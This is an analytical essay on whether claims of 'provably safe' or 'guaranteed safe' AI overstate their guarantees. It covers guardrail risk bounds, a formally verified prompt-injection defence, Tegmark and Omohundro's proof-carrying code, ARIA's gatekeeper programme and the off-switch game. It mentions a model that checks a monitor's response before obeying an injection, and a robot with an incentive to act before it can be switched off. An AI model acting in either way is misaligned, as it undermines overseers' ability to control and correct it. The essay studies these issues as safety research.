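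C-SafeGen has a theorem behind its title. While a language model writes a reply, a guardrail model (a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text) scores it piece by piece, and the system rewrites pieces that score badly. Kang and colleagues define a reply's risk as one minus the probability of "safe" that the guardrail gives it, so a dangerous reply that the guardrail rates as safe counts as low-risk. By default, the same guardrail grades the replies and decides which pieces to rewrite, so the system favours whatever that guardrail fails to recognise as dangerous.

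The main theorem is also worded as a guarantee about individual replies, but its proof bounds only the average risk. Suppose one request in ten always produces a reply with a risk of 1, and the others always produce replies with a risk of 0. If 1,000 calibration requests show the same proportions, the formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.12, which is a valid bound on the average risk of 0.1. But as worded, the theorem would require at least 95% of replies to have a risk of 0.12 or less, and only 90% do.

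Another theorem assumes that if the guardrail flags the beginning of a reply, it would also flag the complete reply. But if a reply repeats a dangerous myth and then refutes it, the guardrail might flag the beginning and not the complete reply. Kang and colleagues state this assumption and say that the theorem leaves out one of the algorithm's resampling steps.

In the experiments, the measured risk stayed within the calculated bounds. This is a useful check of the statistics, but it doesn't show that the replies were safe, because the measured risk is again a guardrail's score. Kang and colleagues nevertheless call their method a foundation for "provably safe LLMs". A more exact claim would be that, with a stated confidence, the average risk score the guardrail gives to replies to similar requests stays below a stated number.

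### Exact wording

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. As soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, the paper's defence, PlanTERS, permanently removes the tools that an injected instruction could misuse. "Relative" refers to a comparison with a reference agent. The definition of security allows useful disclosures and rules out injected leaks that the reference agent couldn't reproduce.

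The theorem covers every plan the agent might follow, and injections that each trigger one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. The conclusion lists what the guarantee leaves out: a model that looks at a secret or a monitor's response before deciding when to obey, a tool whose reply depends on the call, and an untrusted planner. On a plain reading, the second exclusion rules out a search engine, because its reply depends on the query. That is a serious limitation, but a buyer can learn this from the conclusion alone. The proof assistant Isabelle checked every proof, and the researchers compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its Isabelle version. Such a comparison could catch a mismatch like the one in C-SafeGen.

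*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also specifies that its problem concerns one model, one prompt, one output length and one judge of what counts as harmful.

### Does Rice's theorem make AI safety impossible?

Other papers overclaim about what is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) has a section headed "The Central Paradox: A Proof of Logical Impossibility". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. It concludes that evaluating "any non-trivial alignment property" of a sufficiently general AI is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure always gives the right answer.

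Rice's theorem is about what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. Suppose a method could determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a valve. Take a program P that has no access to the valve, and add an instruction to open the valve once P has finished. The new program opens the valve only if P finishes, so the method would also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

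Someone can still prove that a *particular* program never opens the valve. If the program has no instruction that could reach the valve, the proof takes one line. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes this distinction and gives verified software as an example. The developers of the seL4 kernel wrote a program they could verify and never needed a method that works for all programs.

A sound verifier can reject every program it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones. The title *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit precisely. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence* also acknowledges that a verifier can avoid false certificates by failing to certify some safe systems. Rejecting safe systems makes a verifier less useful, but it doesn't make safety impossible.

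A better reason for pessimism is that developers produce neural networks by training them, and even networks far smaller than today's language models are hard to verify with current tools. But this is evidence about current tools and designs, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether better ones will succeed.

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) reports a proof that a simplified task, in which an AI checks its own interpretation of its instructions, is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method for solving such problems that stays fast on every large case, and most experts believe none exists. Young infers that exhaustive checking faces a "provably intractable barrier".

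This concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet the best tool in the 2026 competition settled every problem about aircraft collision warnings. Young also allows that safety may be possible. He proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which engineers can verify without understanding its software.

### Idealised theory and review checklists

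A theorem about a simplified system can still be valuable. Romer admires Solow's theory of growth, which is highly simplified. Reddi and colleagues' example has one variable and three repeating slopes, but it shows that Adam can fail because the influence of rare large slopes fades too quickly. That insight led directly to a proposed repair. The error bound in *MELON* could likewise help a designer decide how many detectors to build, if the designer could make their errors nearly independent.

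Lipton and Steinhardt consider the objection that stricter standards would slow research down. A breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. They accept that more experiments might not have been worth delaying the paper, but they think better practice often takes only a few days and some careful writing. Removing an unjustified "provable" from a title would take even less time. They also suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to get a system to work. A bound for 100 detectors would fail that test if only one detector were being deployed.

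There is little evidence on whether review checklists reduce overclaiming. Pineau and colleagues published a report in 2021 on the reproducibility program that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran in 2019. But reproducibility is a different problem, because other researchers could repeat MELON's experiments exactly and its title would still be too strong. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that overworked reviewers may adopt a "check-list" mentality and reward formulaic papers. A reviewer can quickly tick a box to confirm that a paper states its assumptions, but finding the gap in C-SafeGen requires comparing the theorem with its proof. It might help more to ask reviewers whether the title would still be accurate if the theorem were the paper's only result.

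## Does the phrase "provably safe AI" promise too much?

Some researchers apply "provable" to far more than a single defence or classifier. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proofs to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper's subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

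In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems write *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware checks the proof and runs only code with a valid proof. People keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. An existing checker has only about 300 lines of code, so a person can understand it even if the proof is too long to read. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code, because networks are too messy to verify.

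They illustrate the plan with terrorists who use AGI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Proofs would stop them at every stage, because the design AI would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. Under the plan, an organisation that wants its AGI never to lie, escape or invent bioweapons would run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

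Tegmark's talk on the paper at the research organisation FAR.AI was also titled *Provably Safe AI*. In it, he explained that by "provable" he meant harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics", not persuading a judge. Yet he ended by proposing to outlaw AGI without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least", just as companies can't sell drugs without quantitative limits on side effects.

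A drug trial can't show that a side effect is impossible. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the rate of such reactions, with 95% confidence. Tegmark and Omohundro also use the drug comparison in their paper, writing that drug companies have to "prove" to government experts that a product meets safety standards. This use of "prove" is close to the courtroom sense, which Tegmark rejects in the talk.

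Critics of this programme variously argue that its mathematics is wrong, that it can't achieve its goals, and that its terms mislead people outside the field. These charges are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

### Is the mathematics wrong?

Something that a proof rules out can still happen if the proof's model is wrong, as rowhammer attacks show. This is easy to miss in the claim that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, which sounds undeniable because nobody can do what is impossible. A wrong model doesn't make the theorem false, and Tegmark and Omohundro, who call their paper a manifesto, offer no new theorem to refute.

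One step in their argument goes too far. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This works for a fully described computer. If it can't reach a bad state, listing every state it can reach would prove that, although even a 100-bit memory has more than 10³⁰ possible states.

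If a system can't be proved safe from a partial description of the physical world, then the description leaves open an accident that may be impossible in reality. For example, if the engineers delete the 1.6 m/s speed limit for people from the robot arm's model, they can no longer prove the arm safe, because a hand moving at 100 m/s would fit the remaining assumptions. But if nobody in the actual workshop moves faster than 1.6 m/s, the arm still can't hit anyone at full speed.

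Omohundro later put the point more cautiously in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing that a complex system without a formal proof is "very likely to be unsafe". This is an empirical claim about engineering, and the long record of bugs in unverified software supports it better than Gödel's theorem does.

### Can the programme deliver?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that we can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world. Companies already sell DNA synthesis machines and drones without proof that the machines can't make smallpox or that the drones can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no threat. Dickson argues that if they were remotely practical, we should be able to name several examples.

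Dickson's main example of what formal verification achieves is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer system that helped it land, covering every permitted input. The check did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the computer would survive a short circuit or a faulty transistor. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which programming faults account for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, eliminating every programming fault would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of a safe landing.

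Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson claims that to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data on the body's initial state. When researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

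Omohundro replied in the comments that he agreed with most of these points but drew different conclusions. He argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have tested approximations based on them. He also argued that designers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can build ones whose safety is easy to prove. For example, a DNA machine could require a digital signature from a biosafety authority for each sequence, and erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. When nobody can tell whether a system is safe, Omohundro thinks its builder should have to show that it is.

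The reply about physics is the least convincing. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can work out in detail how water freezes from the fundamental laws alone, without having seen it happen. Engineers use separate approximations for separate problems and add safety margins for effects they can't model.

Omohundro's better answer to the demand for simulations was that a proof often doesn't need one. For example, a weight on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², where m is the weight's mass, v is its speed, k is the spring's stiffness and x is the distance from the resting point. With half a joule of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 cm from the resting point, however long it swings. A commenter doubted that anything so simple exists for complex neural networks. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to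 predict and said he would instead constrain what they can do.

Designing for verification works best when the specification concerns the system itself. A commenter who supports proof-carrying code gave an example of where this approach stops working. A program can carry a proof that it never overruns its memory, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests would require a model of every system it might contact. Even specifications that look simple can depend on the outside world. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but an intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password would not violate that specification.

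Requiring builders to prove that their systems are safe is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they can. If nobody can prove that a chatbot never lies, an organisation that follows this rule can't run the chatbot. The rule would then protect people from that chatbot by banning it, without giving anyone a provably safe AGI.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof certificate to a particular system, and that people would also need reason to trust the hardware. Authentication would expose a swapped certificate, but someone would still have to inspect the circuits. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect them, so they would have to rely on whoever did.

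The advocates expect AI to do much of the work. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems now write many formal proofs, as in the OSS-Verify project. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving, and his doubts were about the world model and the specification.

Tegmark's demonstration supports only the part that Dickson grants. He and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool extracted the network's learned method and rewrote it as ordinary code. They then proved that this code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. This worked because addition has an exact definition, but nobody has one for harmless medical advice.

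### Certainty, bounds and estimates

Dickson also writes that advocates mostly want proofs that "can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%", and that a programme aiming only for rough estimates would be much more reasonable. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because there are several types of proof:

- A yes-or-no proof establishes that a statement is true, such as that two subsystems never operate at the same time.
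- A proof of a sound bound establishes that a probability is no higher than some number, such as a 1% chance that a subsystem will exceed 15°C while it operates.
- A convergence proof gives only an asymptotic guarantee. In Ammann's example, the operators currently expect the calculation to arrive at a bound of 1%.

Ammann is right that a sound bound is more than an estimate but less than certainty of safety. The 1% bound holds whenever the assumptions do, even though the subsystem may still overheat. Ammann acknowledges that a convergence proof is weaker, but says its trustworthiness always increases with computing power. Convergence alone doesn't ensure that, since an estimate can get worse for a long time before it improves. Dickson's distinction between guarantees and estimates still applies to calculations without a known rate of convergence.

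Martinez Suñe replied similarly below Dickson's post. The safety specification can contain a probability, such as a limit on how often harm occurs. The verifier doesn't have to produce a formal proof, because the GS AI paper also accepts a procedure that calculates the bound and converges at a known rate. Martinez Suñe considers the ambitious goal valuable even if nobody can fully reach it, because researchers can use it to assess current methods.

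Dickson answered that for the worst threats, only guarantees very close to 100% are interesting. Even if a DNA machine produces a bioweapon only 1% of the time, people will deliberately try to misuse it, and a single success would be a catastrophe. Dickson also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one near 100%, because both would need extremely detailed simulations of the AI system and its surroundings.

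A 1% bound is little use against an attacker who can keep trying. But the operator of a power grid might be very glad to have a proof that the chance of a major blackout is below 1% a year.

The suspicion about modelling isn't always true. The robot arm's engineers could drop their model of how often workers reach in if they accepted a bound on injuries that was a hundred times weaker. A weaker guarantee can take much less work if a simple component, such as the arm's sensor, stands between the system and the harm. Dickson's point is stronger for a chatbot that might spread misinformation. The harm there depends on what readers believe and whom they tell, so even a loose bound would need some model of those people.

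### Is proof the right thing to ask for?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answer "No" on the If Anyone Builds It website when asked whether they want provably safe AI. They think a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the real world works. They quote Einstein's remark that as far as the laws of mathematics are certain, "they do not refer to reality". Even if people could meet such a standard, they add, it probably wouldn't be worth it, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

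Yudkowsky and Soares would not require anyone to show that their approach guarantees success. They still want development to stop, because they believe that disaster is the expected result of building superintelligence with present knowledge. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, where the quality of the seat belts doesn't matter. People can therefore consider AI extremely dangerous without accepting that proof is the remedy. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, write that anyone who proposes another approach must explain in detail how it guarantees success.

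Their objection applies to an unconditional proof about the real world. It doesn't rule out a guarantee that holds only if its stated assumptions are true, though they clearly wouldn't think such a guarantee is enough to make superintelligence safe today.

### Do the words mislead?

Whether the words mislead depends on what the advocates wrote and what they later defended. All the wording in this table comes from Tegmark and Omohundro, together or separately.

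| Subject | Strong version | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| The programme | The only path to controllable AGI (title) | The only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI (abstract) |
| Harm | Physically impossible (Tegmark's talk) | Within a quantitative bound (end of the same talk) |
| DNA | AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans (paper) | Machines make only sequences on an approved list (Omohundro's later comment) |
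| Hardware | Can no more run forbidden code than the universe can allow perpetual motion (paper) | Researchers still have to bound the errors in models of hardware (the paper's list of open problems) |

The narrower claim about the programme is true almost by definition, because if only a proof counts as a guarantee, only proofs can guarantee anything. The title omits that qualification and rules out every other way of controlling AGI.

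Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to determine which DNA sequences are safe for humans. A list of approved sequences fits their statement that DNA machines wouldn't operate without a proof of safety, but not their claim in the same sentence that a design AI would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's reading was therefore fair.

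Dickson also points out that Tegmark and Omohundro don't mention probability until near the end of their paper, in a list of research problems. There they ask for ways to prove that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below set limits. In response to the objection that nobody can yet formally specify "Don't harm humans", they recommend easier targets, such as cybersecurity. The full paper describes a more modest programme than its title and abstract suggest, but a busy official may not read all of it.

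The critics are selective too. Dickson's claim about failure rates of 0% is about advocates in general, but its only support is a passage from Tegmark and Omohundro. Yet the same post quotes the GS AI paper's aim for DNA machines, which is to keep the risk of harmful uses below a conservative bound. Dickson also quotes Tegmark and Omohundro as worrying that "[formal modeling]" may require AGI, but the bracketed words are Dickson's. The original sentence is about an AI turning its own hidden knowledge into code, and Tegmark and Omohundro then suggest having a second AI study the first one's network instead.

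The defenders reply by citing the more careful paper. Ammann's statement that GS AI doesn't promise "100% safety" is accurate about the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, but it is no defence of the 2023 paper. Outsiders could easily take the two for a single programme, because Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann all co-wrote the 2024 paper. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility and to near-future AI when they argue for importance, though he grants that different people often make the two arguments. A commenter who works on GS AI sees it as one of several imperfect layers of protection, and so considers "guaranteed-safe" a misnomer.

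It is therefore fair to call the headline claims of the 2023 paper and most of Tegmark's talk misleading. The charge is weaker against the GS AI paper, which defines its guarantee relative to a world model, although readers may still take "guaranteed" to mean something stronger. "Provably safe AI" promises too much because it doesn't specify the system, the harm or the assumptions. If someone built and verified Omohundro's DNA machine, an accurate claim would be: "This machine makes only sequences that the biosafety board has signed, provided that the board's signing keys stay secret and the tamper sensors work."

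## How has the vocabulary changed, and why?

By 2013, ten years before Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, advocates of proof on MIRI's staff were already avoiding phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. "Friendly AI" is MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for very capable AI that reliably benefits people. Critics often accused him of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but MIRI couldn't find an example of him using the phrase.

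A reader then found several that came close, and MIRI added them to the post in October 2014. In 2008, Yudkowsky had written about "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase, and about a mind that makes "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He had explained the idea more clearly on a mailing list in 2005. He wrote that a proof doesn't give certainty, because its axioms might contradict each other, but that if they don't, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten.

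Proof would be valuable in an AI that keeps rewriting its own program. If each rewrite had an independent 0.01% chance of adding a fatal fault that testing missed, the AI would have only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 rewrites safely. If the AI instead proves each rewrite correct, further rewrites don't add to the risk in this way, although a mistake in the specification would affect all of them. MIRI thinks Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world, although "Provably Friendly" sounds like a claim about behaviour.

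### "Provably beneficial"

The word "provably" soon returned. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called a 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and gave a chapter of his book *Human Compatible* (2019) almost the same title. He wants machines that try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. In the book, he sketches the kind of theorem he hopes for, which would show that if a machine has certain components, learning methods and surroundings, then with very high probability its behaviour is worth nearly as much to people as the best that any equally powerful machine could achieve. Russell presents this as a research goal and does not claim to have proved it.

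The theorems researchers have proved are much smaller. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a robot that can act at once or first give a person the chance to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to the person. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, while waiting is worth 30, because the person allows the plan if it is good and stops it, which is worth 0, if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. But if the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 5, and the robot does better by acting at once. The theorem is about the robot's incentives, and its result depends on how well the person in the model chooses.

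### From "provable" to "guaranteed"

Advocates were already using "guarantee" alongside "prove" in 2013. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called proof the best current technique for "guaranteeing system safety". He added that physical systems "can only be constrained probabilistically", since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in a computer's memory. He wrote that the most we should hope for is a strict limit on the probability of undesirable outcomes. His 2023 paper with Tegmark left that qualification until near the end, so the wording hasn't moved steadily from bold to cautious.

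The name "guaranteed safe AI" came from an effort to combine several research plans. Ben Goldhaber recalls in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that several researchers met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and realised that their plans were converging. Goldhaber and others held a *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024) in Berkeley the following April, and the GS AI paper appeared in May.

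Dalrymple and colleagues describe the aim as "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". "Quantitative" allows the guaranteed limit on harm to be above zero, and "high-assurance" describes how confident people can be in that limit. The short name "guaranteed safe" leaves out both qualifications.

Dalrymple and colleagues introduce and define the name but don't explain why they chose "guaranteed" over "provable". One plausible reason is that their definition also accepts estimates with only an asymptotic guarantee, which "provable" would describe poorly. Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024) explains that a monthly series that began as "Provable AI Safety Seminars" changed its name to better reflect the intention to discuss a "broad research domain". Lummis, in *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, likewise writes that the series "expanded in scope and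 rebranded".

The old name stayed in use. Omohundro's May 2024 talk to the same seminar was titled *Provable AI Safety*, and its announcement calls physics and mathematical proof the "only two guaranteed principles" for constraining powerful AGI.

A year later, the Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Russell and Tegmark also co-wrote, adopted the phrase "guaranteed safety by design" for both certain and probabilistic guarantees. A policymaker who sees only the phrase can't tell which kind it refers to.

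### ARIA's thesis

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been a major funder of this work. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out its starting point, that scientific world models and mathematical proofs "may be the answer" to getting the benefits of AI without the harm. ARIA then committed £59 million over four years to its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's central idea was a *gatekeeper*, an AI that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that other AI within agreed limits.

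In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis, Dalrymple (2024) asks for a bound on the chance of an unsafe course of events, which must hold for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. In one sample specification, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Suppose that in 100,000 possible storms, an unattended power grid would injure people in 300, and a grid run by the AI would injure people in 50. If only 5 of those 50 involve somebody who would otherwise have been unhurt, the chance is 5 in 100,000, and the AI meets the specification. People still get hurt in 50 storms, which readers might not expect from the words "guaranteed safety".

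ARIA has published two different documents labelled v1.1, followed by a complete rewrite in May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*.

| Part of the thesis | v1.1, main PDF | v1.1, accessible edition | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | "constructing guaranteed safety" | "Constructing safety by design" | None |
| How the programme would channel AI's potential | "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so" | "responsibly" | Sentence dropped |
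| Main object of the guarantee | An autonomous AI system in its surroundings | An autonomous AI system in its surroundings | Things that AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems |
| Results that count | Sound bounds | Sound bounds, and estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they incorporate adversarial training | Quantitative guarantees with checkable certificates; perhaps only consistency for scientific models |

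Dalrymple's accessible edition of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) is the later of the two v1.1 documents, because it describes a reorganisation of the machine-learning work that the main PDF mentions only as a possibility. The file name of Dalrymple's Word copy of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also includes "V1.2". ARIA therefore dropped "guaranteed" from the subtitle during the first version of the thesis. But ARIA still promises "quantitative safety guarantees" throughout the accessible edition, and the list of changes there doesn't mention the subtitle.

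The launch announcement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), doesn't help establish when ARIA's preference changed. It is dated 12 November 2024, but both v1.1 documents already describe the programme as launched, so the text is probably older. In it, Dalrymple compares his aim to the "safety assurances" that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation, so ARIA was already using "assurance" alongside "guaranteed" when the programme began.

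### The change of direction in 2025

The word "assurance" became more prominent when the programme changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple described the plan as a toolkit for "mathematical assurance and auditability". ARIA had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, because he now expected ordinary progress to supply many of the same capabilities soon. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once. They did, and ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the toolkit.

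Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director, says the thesis changed because AI progressed faster than expected and a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers became less likely.

The loss of hope for an agreement helps explain the change in vocabulary, because the original plan needed governments and companies to believe in the guarantees. Dalrymple wanted them to agree on an approach called "AI with quantitative safety guarantees", and had modelled their choice as a game. He estimated that they expected safe superhuman AI to take 30 years of research and to deliver 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, which would make cooperating look undesirable. He hoped a successful programme would change those figures to 13 years and 6%, which in his model would make it rational to cooperate if others did too.

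ARIA cancelled a later round of gatekeeper demonstrations for a related reason, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. It had wanted to show a safer way to deploy AI than giving people access to a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the possibility that developers wouldn't make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had proved false.

Under the new plan, AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on. A proof about a firewall doesn't guarantee anything about what else the AI that wrote the firewall might do. "Guaranteed safe AI" would therefore be a poor name for much of the new work, even if nobody had objected to it.

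### What ARIA still calls a guarantee

"Guarantee" remains common in version 2.0. Ammann wants what AI produces to carry "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". She also describes a planning tool whose recommendations come with guarantees "relative to a formal model", and a database in which any stored theorem is "guaranteed true (modulo the proof checker and its axioms)". The last two phrases specify what the guarantee depends on, but the first doesn't.

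For climate models and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verifiers might check for consistency instead of correctness. This would be a much weaker check, since a model in which every infected person infects exactly two others can be consistent and still badly wrong about an epidemic.

ARIA's publicity also still uses the older words. On its programme page, ARIA hopes that eight new projects, sharing £22 million, could bring "provable security" to widely used software and hardware. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that the American defence research agency DARPA "proved a decade ago" that formally verified software can be made meaningfully secure. He was referring to a programme in which such software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. "Proved" here means shown by experiment, though the software also had mathematical proofs.

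### Did criticism cause the changes?

Criticism clearly led MIRI to change its wording, since MIRI says it did so because the old wording was misunderstood. The evidence that criticism caused the later changes is much weaker. Dickson's critique appeared about three months after the GS AI paper, so it can't have influenced the choice of name. Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, kept the name, and ARIA was still promising quantitative guarantees in May 2026, 21 months after Dickson's post.

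Feedback affected ARIA's plans in 2024. Dalrymple says it led ARIA to bring forward work on applications, and it may also have prompted the new subtitle, though someone at ARIA may simply have thought that "safety by design" sounded better. ARIA's stated reasons are enough to explain most of the wording changes in 2025 and 2026, since the programme itself had changed.

### Does "guaranteed" sound weaker than "provable"?

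Moving from "provable" to "guaranteed" loosens the claim for a mathematician, because GS AI accepts some results that aren't proofs. Other readers may hear a stronger claim, because "guaranteed" describes the outcome and suggests that someone is responsible for it, whereas "provable" describes evidence that someone could produce. The title of MIRI's post, which begins *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee*, also implies that a guarantee is more than a proof.

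Some readers treat "provable" and "guaranteed" as interchangeable. LessWrong's *Guaranteed Safe AI* page, which collects forum posts on the subject, includes one that calls ARIA's thesis a "Provably Safe AI Architecture". In the podcast, Ammann explained the idea using the example of bridges. Engineers can put the chance of a bridge collapsing over ten years below one in a million if nobody exceeds the load limit. Goldhaber spoke of "calibrated estimates" of failure. Listeners could easily conclude that a guarantee, a bound and a good estimate are the same thing.

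These are anecdotes, and MIRI's statement that the misunderstanding is common is based on its staff's experience. No published experiment seems to compare how people read "provably safe" and "guaranteed safe". The nearest evidence concerns words for probability. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por found that readers often interpreted phrases such as "very likely" differently from the panel's definitions, even when they could look up those definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Careful definitions of "guaranteed" in a technical paper may therefore do little to prevent misunderstanding among people who read only the name.

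Researchers could cheaply test whether the wording changes how people understand the claim. They could describe the same system, with the same proven 1% limit on harm, to three groups of people, calling it "provably safe" to one group, "guaranteed safe" to another and "assured to a 1% limit" to the third, and ask each group whether the system can cause harm. With about 400 people in each group, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups if 40% of one and 50% of the other answered "no".

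## Do graded levels of assurance answer the charge?

A grade beside the word "guaranteed" might show how strong a guarantee is, which the word alone doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A defender of GS AI can therefore answer the charge of overstatement by stating a system's level on each scale.

The definition of GS AI is broad. The system needs a quantitative safety guarantee, which can be a "proof certificate, probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance". The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and overapproximate these effects where feasible.

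In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as a chance of harm, to each pairing of an AI with a world model. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". The definition does not specify that set, so a system with a proven 29% chance of causing harm would qualify if society permitted chances up to 30%.

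### The three scales

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
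| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
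| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | An estimate that would become correct if the calculation ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, combined with a search of internal states |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run leaves uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

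Neither level 0 nor level 5 includes a world model. Level 5 doesn't need one because its guarantee holds whatever the world is like. A proof that a program always sorts numbers correctly is a guarantee of this kind. But no such proof could show that a medical chatbot harms nobody, because that depends on facts about patients.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank each approach by the safety it would give "if successfully implemented", so a level describes the method and not how well it worked. If experts audited the robot arm's world model without noticing that it leaves out the soldering iron, the model would still be at level 3.

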